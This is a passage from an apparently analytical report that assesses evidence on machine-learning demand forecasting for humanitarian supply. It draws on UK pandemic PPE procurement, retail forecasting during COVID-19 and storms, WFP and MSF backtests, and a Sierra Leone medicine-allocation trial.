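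Such a rule can be expensive. Suppose a town and a remote valley each have 1,000 people in need, and an agency has $10,000. Delivering a relief kit costs $10 in the town and $25 in the valley.

- Sending everything to the town reaches 1,000 people.
- Giving both places the same number of kits reaches about 570.
- Sending everything to the valley, because people there are worse off, reaches 400.

Some models meant to be fair favour the people who are easiest to reach. Zhan and colleagues present their loss function as a compromise between fairness and efficiency. A person's loss grows faster the longer they wait, up to a maximum, and anyone who receives nothing suffers that maximum. A delivery therefore prevents only the loss that would have built up after it arrived. If the maximum is 100, and people lose 10 while a truck drives to the town and 40 while it drives to the valley, a mask prevents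 a loss of 90 in the town and 60 in the valley. When masks are scarce, the formula favours supplying everyone in the town first.

In *Designing an efficient and equitable humanitarian supply chain dynamically via reinforcement learning*, Jin (2025) trains a program by trial and error to decide which warehouses to open. The program's reward rises with the market value of the demand it meets and falls with the cost. Equity is one of Jin's aims, but the reward has no term for how evenly kits reach different places. A kit counts the same wherever it goes, and nearby places are cheaper to serve. Jin had no realistic demand records and tested the program on simulated demand.

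A total supply figure also doesn't show who went without. *The supply of personal protective equipment (PPE) during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reports on the supply of items such as masks, gowns and gloves in England. Between 20 March and 31 July 2020, national schemes supplied hospital trusts with 80% of their estimated requirement and adult social care providers with 10%. The government expected care providers to buy most of their own equipment, so they were not necessarily short of the other 90%, but many reported coming extremely close to running out. At first, officials also sent every trust the same amount, regardless of need, because no national body knew how much each one had.

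### The cost of ordering too much

A high shortage cost justifies a lot of stock, but each extra box is needed less often. Raising the clinic's target from 99% to 99.9% would take 15 more boxes and reduce the average shortfall by less than 0.07 boxes a month. An agency with a fixed budget has to take the money for those boxes from something else, perhaps vaccines. Co, the cost of a leftover box, then includes the good those vaccines would have done, not just the box's price. If that raised Co from 1 to 11 while Cu, the cost of being one box short, stayed at 99, the best target would fall from 99% to 90%, or about 126 boxes.

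In 2018 the UK health department reorganised NHS Supply Chain, which buys for hospitals in England, to save money. The organisation beat its savings targets in 2019–20 but had no targets for resilience, according to the National Audit Office. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 Report* on procurement (Hallett, 2026) found that the company running NHS Supply Chain was set up for "predictable worlds". In late April 2020, central stocks held 13,700 gowns against an estimated need for 454,500 a day.

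The department and the consultancy McKinsey had by then modelled how much equipment health and care workers would need over 90 days if they followed official guidance. Officials couldn't see what hospitals already had, so they bought as if hospitals had nothing. Hallett found that the modellers also erred on the side of caution. Between February and July 2020, the department ordered 32 billion items for £12.5 billion. It was distributing about 503 million items a month, and the National Audit Office calculated that at that rate the order could last around five years.

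Much of the equipment went to waste. Markson (2024) reports that the audit office later found the department had written off £9.9 billion of the £13.6 billion it spent on equipment. Storage cost nearly £200 million in the first nine months of 2022–23, according to the House of Commons Committee of Public Accounts (2023). The surplus also made stock records worse. In its audit of the 2021–22 accounts, the National Audit Office found that the department could not reach 5 billion items in containers to count them.

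The audit office and Hallett both describe estimates of need made without good data on stock or use, and neither mentions AI in explaining how officials set the buying targets. The case is therefore evidence of what over-ordering can cost, but not of how an AI tool performs. Forecasting error accounts for only part of the £9.9 billion, which also includes defective and unsuitable goods and a fall in market prices from extreme levels. At 2019 prices, the items ordered by July 2020 would have cost £2.5 billion.

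Hallett concludes that too much equipment was better than too little, and that some excess was hard to avoid. That is convincing for April, when gowns had almost run out, but less so for goods that arrived after the worst shortages. New suppliers delivered 235 million items in April and May combined, and almost 4.2 billion in August. The August deliveries could help in a later wave, which officials had reason to fear, but they came too late for staff who lacked gowns in April. When a shortage can kill, buyers have reason to pay for speed as well as quantity, yet only about 14% of the new suppliers' deliveries in April and May came by air.

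Governments can also reserve supplies without buying them, which reduces the cost of unused stock. Before the pandemic, the UK had eight "just in time" contracts for 6.8 million respirator masks and 2.5 million pairs of safety glasses. No supplier delivered the agreed amount, partly because foreign governments restricted exports. The only delivery was 149,000 masks, which arrived late. Such contracts are likely to work better in a local disaster than in a pandemic.

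## What happened to commercial tools during the pandemic and in storms?

When COVID-19 arrived, companies kept using their forecasting tools to serve their own customers. Their experience shows how a sudden change in conditions affects these tools when they aren't also being moved to an aid agency. But few companies published measurements, and many of the available figures come from firms that sell forecasting software or advice.

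### Shopping in spring 2020

Instacart is a US grocery delivery service whose workers collect customers' orders from supermarket shelves. A machine-learning model predicts whether each product will be in stock at each shop, so that the app can suggest replacing anything likely to be missing. Panic buying emptied the shelves from mid-March 2020, and the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61%, according to *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020).

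The engineers had been training the model on several weeks of records of which items workers found. They cut this to ten days at most, updated the predictions every hour instead of every three hours, and retuned the model's settings. By 9 June, accuracy had recovered to about 85%. The share of wrong predictions had risen from 7% to 39% and then fallen to 15%, so after three months the model was still wrong about twice as often as before. Vanian does not report how accurate the model would have been without the changes. Panic buying eased over the same months, so the changes may explain only part of the improvement.

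Ten days of data can be enough for Instacart because its workers constantly report what they find on the shelves. A Médecins Sans Frontières project that orders every four to six months would usually place no orders in that time. In the week before Vanian's article, protests over the death of George Floyd affected which shops were open and what people bought, so even Instacart had to keep retraining its model.

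A company that supplies sauces and condiments to shops in India needed outside help after bulk orders broke its automated inventory system. Rajeev Sharma of Pactera Edge, an AI consulting firm, said the system "was never trained on a spike like this", according to The Lowdown Blog's *How Consumers' Weird Pandemic Buying Behavior Is Messing Up AI Models* (2020), a reprint of an MIT Technology Review article. This is one anecdote from a firm that sells such repairs, but one would expect a model trained only on ordinary orders to fail this way.

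Amazon's logistics, which algorithms mostly run in normal times, struggled too. Gizmodo reports that bottled water and toilet paper ran short, and that one- and two-day deliveries arrived several days late. Amazon had to change its purchasing, transport and dealings with outside sellers to put essential goods first. A better demand forecast would not have been enough, because the company's priorities had also changed.

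Kahn (2020), in *This is not a drill*, reports a proposal for dealing with such shocks: companies could keep a second model that is less efficient but harder to break, and fall back on it in extreme events. Many retailers fell back on people instead. Fildes, Kolassa and Ma (2022), in *Post-script*, an update of their review of retail forecasting research, conclude that human judgement inevitably replaced models for many products at first. Forecasters also had to sort the new sales records by hand:

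- Zeros from closed shops or empty shelves said nothing about future demand, so forecasters had to mark them as invalid.
- Some sales were real but unlikely to recur, such as the enormous response to promotions on olive oil while people feared shortages.
- Other sales, such as those of face masks, reflected changes that might last. A model can represent these with an extra input that switches on when the change begins, or with the number of COVID-19 cases.

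Fildes and his co-authors add that retailers had no established system for combining planners' judgement with a model's output, and that people probably give the two the wrong weights. But they think abandoning models altogether would be dangerous, since seasonal patterns may persist even when the level of sales changes.

### How much less accurate forecasts became

By September 2021, Fildes and colleagues had found no published research on how COVID-19 affected forecasting at individual retailers. They suspected that retailers' forecasters had been too busy to work with academics.

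Some of the largest measurements come from E2open, a supply chain software company. Its *Blueprint for Managing Supply Chain Disruptions of Any Size* covers the North American operations of global manufacturers of essential goods, such as food and health products, from January to August 2020. In the table below, 100 is the pre-pandemic level.

| Period in 2020 | Weekly forecast error | Shipments as a share of orders |
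|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 11 March | 100 | 100 |
| 11 March to 5 May | almost 145 at the peak, then nearly 130 | 87 |
| 6 May to 1 August | nearly 130 | 90 |

Forecasts got clearly worse, but they did not collapse as Instacart's predictions did. The two measures are not directly comparable, though, and an average over many products can hide very large errors. E2open (2021) later studied more than $200 billion worth of consumer goods and found that planning error had risen by over 20%. Extreme error, the company's term for cases where forecasts and shipments differ by more than a factor of two, had risen by over 33%.

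However, shipments are a poor measure of forecast accuracy in a shortage. Over the same period, service levels fell from 99% to 83%. If customers order 100 boxes and the manufacturer can ship only 83, a perfect forecast of orders will look 20% too high.

E2open (2024), using data from 2019 to 2023, reports that planning error rose by 21 percentage points for slow-selling items, which made up 85% of all items, but by only 11 points for the best sellers. E2open suggests carrying fewer products, but a hospital can't stop stocking an antivenom just because few patients need it.

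*Forecast reconciliation for vaccine supply chain optimization* (2023), a study from outside the software industry, tested several forecasting methods on vaccine supply data from before and after the start of COVID-19. Accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount after the pandemic began, even though the models had more training data by then. The two methods that were best before the pandemic were still the best afterwards, so a company could have kept its ranking of methods but would have needed to raise its estimate of their errors.

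Forecast accuracy did not drop at every company. *Comparison Analysis of Facebook's Prophet, Amazon's DeepAR+ and CNN-QR Algorithms* (2021) ran backtests for a distribution company in Bosnia and Herzegovina. For the most popular items, accuracy improved slightly in the first 12 months of COVID-19, which the study attributes mainly to a longer sales history. Its conclusion that the approach copes well with unexpected changes is too strong, because popular items are usually the easiest to forecast and a 12-month comparison can hide a few weeks of very poor forecasts.

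*Machine learning-based sales forecasting during crises* (Tabak Kizgin, Alp and colleagues, 2025) studied a Turkish women's clothing company with 284 stores. The company's sales fell by 20% on average during the pandemic, but boot sales fell by more than half and sweatshirt sales rose by over 35%. Boosted trees made the best forecasts for the product groups whose sales changed most. However, the models were trained on sales from both before and during the pandemic, so the result shows that they can learn from a crisis once it is in the data, but not how well they would have forecast sales in March 2020.

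*Forecasting Sales Profiles of Products in an Exceptional Context* used a machine-learning method that had worked in regular conditions, but the researchers had to add a separate correction for each group of products to make the forecasts fit the pandemic.

### Did machine learning gain ground?

Some firms argue that the pandemic made machine learning more valuable. Oliver Wyman's *Machine Learning Has Revolutionized Forecasting During COVID-19* says that the consultancy used to expect machine learning to improve forecast accuracy by 15% over statistical systems, and that the improvement rose to about 40% after the pandemic hit. At one company that sells to other businesses, machine learning gave the better forecast for 71% of 28,000 products.

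A machine-learning system can increase its advantage over a statistical system while performing much worse than before. Suppose the statistical system had an average error of 20% before the pandemic and the machine-learning system had 17%, which is 15% lower. If the errors then rose to 50% and 30%, the machine-learning system's error would be 40% lower than the statistical system's, but nearly double its own pre-pandemic level.

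Oliver Wyman also concedes that no method could produce reliable forecasts at first, because there were no data on the new situation. In its experience, machine learning needs three to four weeks of data to pick up a change in retail trends, and two to three months in aerospace, so its claim is about recovery after a shock. A retailer may be able to tolerate a month's delay, but the most urgent part of an earthquake response would be over by then.

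E2open makes the bolder claim that its AI cut forecast error by 30% even in the first weeks of the pandemic, and by 37% in the recovery. If true, the 30% cut would have brought error at the peak back to about the level that ordinary methods achieved before the pandemic. The claim is plausible because the software uses data from shop tills, store stocks and warehouses, so a manufacturer can see a surge in sales before the shops' orders arrive. A clinic that hands out free medicine and keeps poor records doesn't have comparable data.

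E2open later said the advantage stayed at one-third throughout the pandemic. If it was also one-third before the pandemic, the AI's error must have grown by the same percentage as everyone else's.

Both firms have an interest in these results. Oliver Wyman advises companies on adopting machine learning, and E2open sells the software it evaluated. The firms chose the clients, the measures and the methods to compare against. To argue that its product is better, E2open cites reports that other vendors told clients to switch their AI off. Those reports also suggest that E2open's results may not be typical of the industry.

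Independent evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* (2021) tested models of New York's electricity demand without adapting them to the pandemic. Over the ten weeks after the stay-at-home order, three neural networks had average errors of 4.5% to 5.3%, while ARIMA, an older statistical method, was too inaccurate to be useful. But the networks' daily errors peaked above 10% between about day 40 and day 60. Electricity is also an easy test, because meters record nearly all consumption and households can't stockpile it.

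Fildes and colleagues had no product to sell in their review, although one of them, Kolassa, worked for the software company SAP. In 2019 they judged the evidence for machine learning in retail weak. Two years later they concluded that machine learning is more accurate on average, provided that one model learns from many related products. Separate machine-learning models for each product did worse than a simple regression.

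A method that is more accurate on average can still do worse on many products. In one comparison that the review cites, exponential smoothing had the worst average accuracy of all the methods, yet it was the best method for more products than any other, so it must have been far off on some of the rest. In the M5 retail contest, a leading machine-learning entry beat exponential smoothing on only 58.5% of product-shop combinations.

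The M5 data come from ordinary trading before the pandemic, so they cannot show which method works better in a shock. Fildes and his co-authors write that "there are no automatic routes available" for an event as dramatic as COVID-19. Like Cohen and colleagues, they question whether the gains from machine learning always justify the cost.

### Storms that forecasters see coming

Winter storms recur, and weather forecasts usually give several days' warning. Before Winter Storm Fern crossed the United States in January 2026, Walmart used AI and historical weather data to predict shifts in demand, according to Fortune. The company says it placed ice melt and water where people would need them several days earlier than it could have without AI. It also diverted hundreds of thousands of goods from threatened facilities to secondary distribution centres. It chose among such plans by testing them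 on a simulation of the transport network linking its facilities. Once the storm arrived, software was to plan routes for trailers already loaded with essentials.

Walmart had a warning and records of what followed similar warnings. Evan Gold of Planalytics, which helps retailers plan for weather, said that sales of goods such as heaters, blankets and shovels were rising by 50% to 500% as people prepared. A 500% rise would be far outside one shop's ordinary sales, but a national chain has records from many winter storms. Walmart removes freak events from its records, which should do little harm to its planning for winter storms if it keeps the data on storms that recur.

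However, Walmart made these statements before the storm was over, so they describe its plan, not how many shops ran out or how much ice melt ended up in the wrong place. In July, *How Walmart uses AI to limit weather disruptions in its supply chain* (Garland, 2026) reported that the company uses technology to reroute and position stock before severe weather. Continued use suggests that managers find the approach helpful, but it doesn't show whether Walmart did better than in earlier storms.

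Hurricanes also give people time to prepare. *Impact of natural disasters on consumer behavior* (Alatrista-Salas, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) cites research on Twitter use which found that people posted more while preparing for hurricanes, but sought recovery information during tornadoes and floods. It also cites a project in which the bank BBVA and UN Global Pulse, a UN data initiative, used card payments and cash withdrawals to map how Hurricane Odile affected people in Mexico and how they recovered. Such payment data could help a retailer learn when and where buying changes. They are less useful for deciding which products to send, because a card payment usually records the shop and the amount but not what was bought.

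### One flood, three patterns of buying

Alatrista-Salas and colleagues studied the floods that El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, brought to Peru in 2017. Their data covered 116.8 million card payments by about 1.5 million people between June 2016 and May 2017. They trained a statistical model for each of 42 districts of Lima on data from before the mid-February floods, then used it to estimate what purchases would have been without the floods. Actual purchases were below this estimate in 20 districts, above it in 11 and about equal to it in the other 11.

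A retailer that raised its forecasts by the same percentage across Lima would therefore have been wrong about the direction of change in nearly half the districts. The affected districts tended to be close to the rivers that flooded, so a flood map might have improved the forecast. Activity surged at some pharmacies, hospitals, grocery shops and petrol stations, but fell at sellers of non-essential goods. Other petrol stations lost sales because they ran out of fuel or people could not reach them, so lower sales did not always mean lower demand.

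The researchers used spending in neighbouring Callao to estimate what spending would have been without the floods, so their results are biased if the floods also changed spending in Callao. The card data also leave out cash purchases. Merchants told the researchers that the number of customers had not fallen, which is hard to reconcile with the drop in card payments.

More floods in March affected over a million people across Peru, compared with 8,299 in February, yet spending in Lima changed less. The researchers suggest that Peruvians generally coped well because they are used to such events, which occur every two to four years. Lima's residents had also just been through the February floods. But the study can't separate the effect of familiarity from other explanations, such as the lack of serious damage to inner Lima's vital infrastructure.

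### Are familiar hazards easier?

These cases partly support the idea that commercial tools can manage familiar hazards but not new ones. The pandemic clearly hurt forecasts at Instacart and at the manufacturers E2open studied. The evidence that tools do well in familiar storms is weaker, because Walmart has described its preparations but hasn't published results, and the Peru study measured buying but didn't test a retailer's forecasts.

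Forecasts can also stay inaccurate after a crisis has become familiar. By the summer of 2020, companies had months of pandemic data, but forecast error at E2open's manufacturers was still nearly 30% above normal. Shops, governments and customers kept changing what they did, so data from the previous month was soon out of date. Conversely, the Bosnian distributor's best-selling products stayed predictable even though nobody there had experienced such a pandemic before.

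In *Forecasting and planning during a pandemic*, Nikolopoulos, Punia and colleagues (2020) used the experience of countries that COVID-19 reached early to forecast its growth in countries it reached later. They then used Google searches and simulated lockdowns to estimate the extra demand for products before sales data were available. This gives planners estimates to use in the first weeks of a pandemic, although searches for toilet paper may reflect worry more than need.

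Even a well-tested storm forecast from a retailer would cover only part of the demand a relief agency needs to predict. A retailer's busiest days may come before the storm, when people with money stock up. Requests to food banks spike after a hurricane, and many may come from people who could not afford to prepare. A model trained on sales before storms has no data on what those people will need.

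## Do commercial forecasting methods work on aid agencies' own data?

Training a commercial forecasting method on an aid agency's own records removes one source of distribution shift, because the model learns from relief data instead of retail data. Only a few researchers have tested this. In their tests, the commercial methods mostly did better than the averages and plans agencies already use, but the data came almost entirely from long-running programmes.

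### Food deliveries in 80 countries

Lindell ran the main test with the team behind SCOUT, a World Food Programme (WFP) planning tool. Lindell forecast how many tonnes of each food each country office would hand over in each of the next 12 months, for each type of programme, such as school meals. The records cover 80 countries, 47 foods and 19 types of programme. They contain 1,602 series, of which 817 were active in the final test year. About half the monthly figures are zero. The average is 370 tonnes, but the largest is about 138,000. Lindell classed only 4% of the series as smooth and 74% as lumpy, which means that months without handovers are common and the amounts vary widely.

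The WFP's country offices already submit monthly plans, which are a kind of forecast. The plans are too high on average, most likely because many offices assume the best case for funding. Lindell therefore also tested a corrected version. If a country has recently handed over 70% of what it planned, the correction multiplies its new plans by 0.7.

Lindell chose LightGBM partly because of its success in the M5 retail contest, where the data also contain many zeros. It trains quickly, learns from all the series at once and accepts extra inputs. Lindell's extra inputs included the plans, food in stock, the agency's spending, economic growth, inflation and estimates of hunger. The direct version uses a separate model to predict each of the 12 months. The recursive version uses one model to predict the next month, then uses that prediction as an input for the month after, and so on.

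Lindell divided each series by a scale before training, so that the model would not have to learn how large each operation was. The scale is the average of mean monthly handovers over the past year and mean monthly plans for the coming year. Suppose a country handed over 100 tonnes a month last year and plans 500 a month next year. The scale is 300, and if the model predicts 1.2 times the scale, the forecast is 360 tonnes. Scaling also raises the limit on what boosted trees can forecast. In the earlier example of a flooded shop, it helped only after sales had risen. Because this scale includes plans, the forecast can rise before handovers do, as long as the country office has put the increase in its plans.

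### How much better the forecasts were

Lindell ranked the methods by a score that combines error and bias. Lower scores are better:

score = weighted error + ½ × bias

To calculate the weighted error, Lindell squared the monthly errors in each series, so that large misses counted for more, and took the square root of their average. Lindell then divided the result by the typical error of a forecast that repeats last month's figure, to make large and small series comparable. Series that had moved more food in the previous 12 months got more weight. Bias is how far forecasts are consistently too high or too low, relative to average handovers.

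Direct LightGBM had a weighted error of 1.24 and a bias of 0.18. Its score was the error plus half the bias, or 1.24 + 0.09 = 1.33. A score above 1 is not necessarily poor, because the score compares forecasts up to 12 months ahead with a forecast one month ahead.

Lindell used an expanding-window backtest, in which the training period grows with each run. The table gives averages over 40 runs, each forecasting 12 months. The average miss is a percentage of average handovers, and the last column shows how much the score varied between runs.

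| Method | Score | Average miss | Bias | Standard deviation of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country offices' plans | 1.99 | 91% | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.66 | 79% | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Six-month average | 1.52 | 72% | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Corrected plans | 1.43 | 70% | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Recursive LightGBM | 1.37 | 62% | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| Direct LightGBM | 1.33 | 59% | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Direct LightGBM averaged with corrected plans | 1.27 | 61% | 0.13 | 0.30 |

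Most of the improvement over the agency's plans didn't require machine learning. Multiplying the plans by a correction ratio cut the score from 1.99 to 1.43, and direct LightGBM cut it by only another 0.10. Even then, the average error was 59% of average handovers, which is large for deciding how much grain to buy.

Direct LightGBM's advantage over the six-month average and both sets of plans was statistically significant. Lindell tested this by randomly swapping the methods' errors a million times to see how often chance alone would produce such a difference. The test treats the errors as independent, but 40 forecasts of 12 months each, drawn from about seven years of data, must overlap heavily, so the test probably understates the uncertainty.

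The advantage also depended on the period. It was largest in 2023, when handovers were falling and the six-month average lagged behind. Handovers were steadier in the final test year, from April 2024 to March 2025. In a first round of tests on that year, before the final tuning, corrected plans scored 0.89, direct LightGBM 0.93 and the six-month average 0.95. Those results alone would have given an agency little reason to adopt machine learning.

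LightGBM's accuracy in the earlier years may be partly due to hindsight. Lindell had no archive of past economic forecasts and trained the models on recorded growth and inflation, so a backtest for 2022 may have used figures that nobody knew at the time. The effect is probably small for the direct version, which relied mostly on stock, plans and past handovers. It matters more for the recursive version, the only one whose errors did not grow during the 2023 decline. Lindell suggests that an input for the agency's yearly food spending helped it predict the decline. If that input was the amount the WFP later recorded rather than the amount it expected beforehand, the result would be much less impressive.

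### What the country offices know

The best score, 1.27, came from averaging direct LightGBM's forecasts with the corrected plans. The difference from LightGBM alone is not statistically significant, and the model already has the plans as an input, so the result doesn't show that planners have information the model lacks.

Averaging the model's forecast with the corrected plan can also help even if it adds no information, because opposite errors partly cancel out. If a country hands over 100 tonnes, the model forecasts 80 and the corrected plan is 110, the average is 95, which is closer than either. Something similar happened in the backtest, where LightGBM tended to forecast too little. Nearly half of the improvement in the score came from lower bias, while the average error rose slightly, from 59% to 61%.

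Other results give better evidence of human knowledge. The plans were among the inputs that most affected LightGBM's forecasts. The plans' accuracy also dropped noticeably between the third and fourth month ahead, which suggests that country offices know a good deal about the coming quarter and less about later months. A plan can also include an expansion that has not started yet and so does not appear in data on past handovers.

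Lindell's results support correcting the plans and then using them together with a model, but they don't show how much of the accuracy comes from the planners. The clearest way to measure that would be to train the same model without the plans and see how much less accurate it is, but Lindell doesn't report this comparison.

### Unstable forecasts

In one backtest run, the recursive version's forecasts grew rapidly out of control. This is a known risk of the design, because each prediction becomes an input for the next and errors can compound. A model that adds 10% too much at every monthly step would forecast 3.1 times the correct amount after 12 months. The recursive version's score varied more than twice as much between runs as the direct version's, even though their averages were close. An agency that bought food based on the one bad run could waste more money than the model saved in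 all the others.

The quantile forecasts, which a planner needs to set safety stock, were unstable. Lindell trained a separate model for each of five quantiles, from 10% to 90%. With some settings, the errors were orders of magnitude larger than average, and the upper quantiles were the least stable. Lindell therefore tuned each model separately and smoothed the forecasts with a seven-month rolling average. Smoothing reduced the average error by only about 4%, and Lindell still calls the forecasts quite unstable. In the final test year, 90.1% of handovers were below the smoothed 90% forecast, almost exactly as intended. But only 41% were below the 50% forecast, which was therefore too low.

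That is a good result for the 90% quantile, but it comes from one fairly steady year, because Lindell did not backtest the quantile forecasts. Averaging over seven months would also tend to flatten a sudden jump. The highest quantile tested was 90%, whereas the clinic in the earlier antibiotic example needed 99%.

### Sudden increases

Lindell's largest errors were in series where handovers had been very low and then rose sharply. Some events, such as coups, new conflicts and natural hazards, don't appear in the plans or any other input before they happen. When a country office had already planned the increase, LightGBM forecast part of it, while the six-month average did very poorly. But the forecasts generally stayed below the plans.

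Because of this caution, the model badly underestimated a real spike in one series, but it was also much closer than the plan in late 2024, when the office expected a large increase that did not come. A model that discounts all planned increases will often be right when funding is short, but it will be wrong in the emergencies that donors do fund, when errors matter most.

At most, these examples show that the model's forecasts can partly reflect a warning that a country office has already given, not that the model can anticipate an emergency. Lindell charts individual series, chosen because the forecasts were especially good or bad, and gives no separate error rate for operations that grew quickly. The series are anonymous, so readers can't tell which increases followed a disaster and which came from ordinary programme decisions.

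Two details make the method even less informative about new emergencies. First, the forecast is automatically zero if a country has had no handovers of a food for 12 months and plans none. Second, the weights in the score depend on how much food each series moved over the previous 12 months. An operation that starts from nothing has a weight of zero, so missing it completely adds nothing to the weighted error and can affect only the bias. A forecasting method could therefore score well on the WFP's data while failing in every new operation.

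### Médecins Sans Frontières and its own forecasts

Medical supplies are harder to forecast than food in one respect, because an agency has to stock thousands of items, many of which patients rarely need. *Demand Forecasting and Order Planning for Humanitarian Logistics* (van der Laan, van Dalen and colleagues, 2016) examined more than 2,000 items that 19 long-term projects of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) used in 2013. It found that MSF's forecasts were most accurate during armed conflict.

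The study assessed MSF's existing forecasts, not a commercial algorithm, so it can't show whether machine learning would have done better, but it does provide a baseline for comparison. According to Lindell, project staff based their forecasts on average consumption over a year and on current use. The forecasts were too high on average, like the WFP's plans, but extra stock of the wrong items doesn't prevent shortages, and 22% of items still ran out at some point.

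The two agencies seem to have overestimated for different reasons. WFP offices hoped for more funding than they got, while MSF's clinics wanted to avoid running out. The reason affects whether a correction would last. If headquarters multiplied every MSF request by 0.7, staff who feared shortages could ask for more. Rotterdam School of Management recommends that clinics give unbiased forecasts and leave the safety margin to the planners in Amsterdam. Many doctors in the projects stay for only a year, so new staff may not know how far off earlier forecasts were, but software could keep that record.

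### Irregular demand in the warehouse

*On the inventory performance of demand forecasting methods of medical items* (Rostami-Tabar, Hasni and Babai, 2022) measures how well forecasts work when a warehouse uses them to set its stock. The data cover 36 months of demand for 1,254 medical items at an international humanitarian organisation. The summary mentions three warehouses, but the results cover four, in Afghanistan, Mali, Nigeria and Switzerland.

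They compared five methods that manufacturers use to forecast demand for spare parts, which also sell irregularly. The first is ordinary exponential smoothing. The second, Croston's method, separately estimates the size of an order and the gap between orders, then divides the size by the gap. The third corrects a known upward bias in Croston's method. The last two use bootstrapping, which builds thousands of possible futures by drawing at random from past records.

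An invented example shows why bootstrapping might help. Suppose clinics order 60 boxes of a drug every third month and none in between. Demand averages 20 boxes a month, with a standard deviation of 28. A planner who assumes demand follows a bell curve and wants enough stock for 85% of months would hold 20 + 1.04 × 28, or about 49 boxes. That is too few for any order of 60, so the warehouse would meet demand in only 67% of months. Bootstrapping resamples the past months, so about a third of its simulated months have an order of 60. Its 85% quantile is therefore 60 boxes, enough for any order on record.

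Rostami-Tabar and colleagues simulated a warehouse that reviews its stock every month, with service targets from 85% to 99%. When deliveries took one month, only one of the five methods, a bootstrap, reached even the 85% target, and it missed it in Nigeria, where demand was most irregular. All the methods did better when deliveries took five months, but they still missed the 99% target in most cases. The bootstraps generally provided better service than the other methods for the same amount of stock.

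The comparison may slightly favor the bootstraps, because the researchers used one fixed smoothing setting for the other three methods instead of tuning it for each item. More importantly, bootstrapping, much like a decision tree, cannot produce an order far larger than any in the records. Both versions can combine past orders in new ways, and one adds small random changes, but both would miss a jump from 60 boxes to 600 during an outbreak.

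Rostami-Tabar and colleagues did not test machine learning, which they describe as the natural next step. Their study is still the most useful of these for a warehouse manager because they report how often stock would have run out. A planner who set a target of 85% and trusted the software would often have unknowingly fallen short of it.

### A test on contraceptives

*A Novel Hybrid Approach to Contraceptive Demand Forecasting* tests machine learning on health products in routine supply, not in an emergency. It used 1,360 monthly series from health sites in Côte d'Ivoire between 2016 and 2019 to forecast up to three months ahead. Errors are scaled so that 1 equals the typical past error of repeating the figure from the same month a year earlier. The three-month average, which matches what the sites use, had an error of 1.37. Two machine learning models, LightGBM and a random forest, had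 errors of 0.83 and 0.74.

These gains are much larger than the WFP's, but the test was easier. The forecast horizon was shorter, and the researchers removed every series with stockouts or missing values because they were not studying how to handle those problems. Stockouts and missing records are among the main reasons to doubt that a retail method will work in a clinic, so the result applies to the better-kept records.

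The study also tried combining machine learning with expert forecasts. It had no forecasts from real planners, so it used a calculation based on population and contraceptive use. This calculation had an average error of 16 on its own, yet adding it to a group of machine-learning models reduced their error from 0.85 to 0.78. The combination was not significantly better than LightGBM alone. Adding a very inaccurate forecast can evidently still reduce a group's error, which is another reason not to treat the WFP result as proof of planners' insight.

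### Which simple method to beat

More complicated statistical methods did not reliably improve forecasts in these studies. On the contraceptive data, exponential smoothing and ARIMA were no better than the three-month average. In Lindell's first round of tests, ARIMA scored 2.29, worse than every other method, including the uncorrected plans. Lindell cites Ouchtar, t'Serstevens and Rahman, who forecast medical items for an unnamed agency and also found ARIMA the least accurate. They concluded that simple methods do well and are easier to revise quickly.

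A vendor could therefore make its product look good by comparing it with ARIMA. A plain average, or the agency's own plans after correction, is a harder test. In the final year of WFP data, a six-month average did better than a 12-month one, scoring 0.95 against 1.14. Thakur-Weigold and colleagues report that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a 12-month average for its medical orders. Medicines may behave differently from food, but the ICRC could try a shorter window with very little effort.

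### Funded deliveries are not need

WFP handovers depend on funding as well as need, so an accurate forecast of handovers can fall while hunger grows. Lindell attributes the low bias of the WFP forecasts to a downward trend in the data, which came from shrinking funds.

In the direct version of LightGBM, the most influential input was a measure of food in stock. The more food a country office had, the more it handed over. Estimates of hunger had little effect, perhaps because they were available for only about 15% of the data, or 53% after Lindell carried old values forward. Whether or not that is the reason, the model mainly predicts how much food the WFP will be able to deliver.

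This creates a risk if the agency uses the forecasts to set stock levels. As with the flooded clinic's records, a low forecast could appear accurate because the agency would store less food and country offices would have less to hand over. Lindell assumes that plans and stock levels don't depend on the forecasts, which was true in a backtest but might not be once the agency used the model.

Logistics Cluster's *Inventory Planning and Management*, a practical guide for aid workers, advises agencies to base forecasts on real consumption and not to confuse them with a project's goals. Early in a response, the guide says, consumption may be impossible to know, and planners may have only project plans and available funds to work from. It advises them to revisit the forecast after a few months.

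The warehouse study had three years of records, the contraceptive study four and the WFP study seven. For a programme with a similar history, the evidence supports trying LightGBM alongside corrected plans, and bootstrapping for items that clinics seldom order. A planner has no such history in the first weeks after an earthquake, and none of these studies tested forecasts under those conditions.

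## Have these tools improved supply when used in the field?

A backtest can show that a forecast would have been more accurate, but not that more people would have received medicine or food, because planners may ignore the forecast, trucks may arrive late, or there may be nothing to send. The best field evidence comes from Sierra Leone, where the government introduced a machine-learning system in randomly chosen districts. The World Food Programme uses planning software on a larger scale, but most of the evidence is its own estimates of the money saved.

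### Sharing out free medicine in Sierra Leone

Since 2010, public clinics in Sierra Leone have provided free care and medicine to pregnant women and children under five. International donors supply most of the medicine, and the National Medical Supplies Agency distributes it quarterly. In *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026) cite agency officials who said that about 42% of clinics' requests went unfilled. Some clinics ran short of medicine while others had more than they could use before it expired.

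The agency used an Excel tool that estimated demand from average use over the previous three months. Officials typically set aside 70% of the stock for smaller facilities and 15% for each of two groups of hospitals, then divided these shares according to population, poverty and requests. They often used outdated requests because they were short of time. The three-month average also missed seasonal changes, and district pharmacists frequently changed the tool's figures by hand.

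The new system forecasts demand at each clinic and then calculates how to share out the available stock.

### Forecasting from 37 months of records

The only digital records of demand at each clinic were monthly consumption figures in a government health database. For the first allocation, each product at each clinic had at most 37 figures, from January 2020 to January 2023, and many were missing or unreliable.

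The researchers dropped records in which the stock figures did not add up or were all zero. They also dropped months with a stockout, when consumption may be lower than demand, and the top and bottom 5% of values, which might be typing errors.

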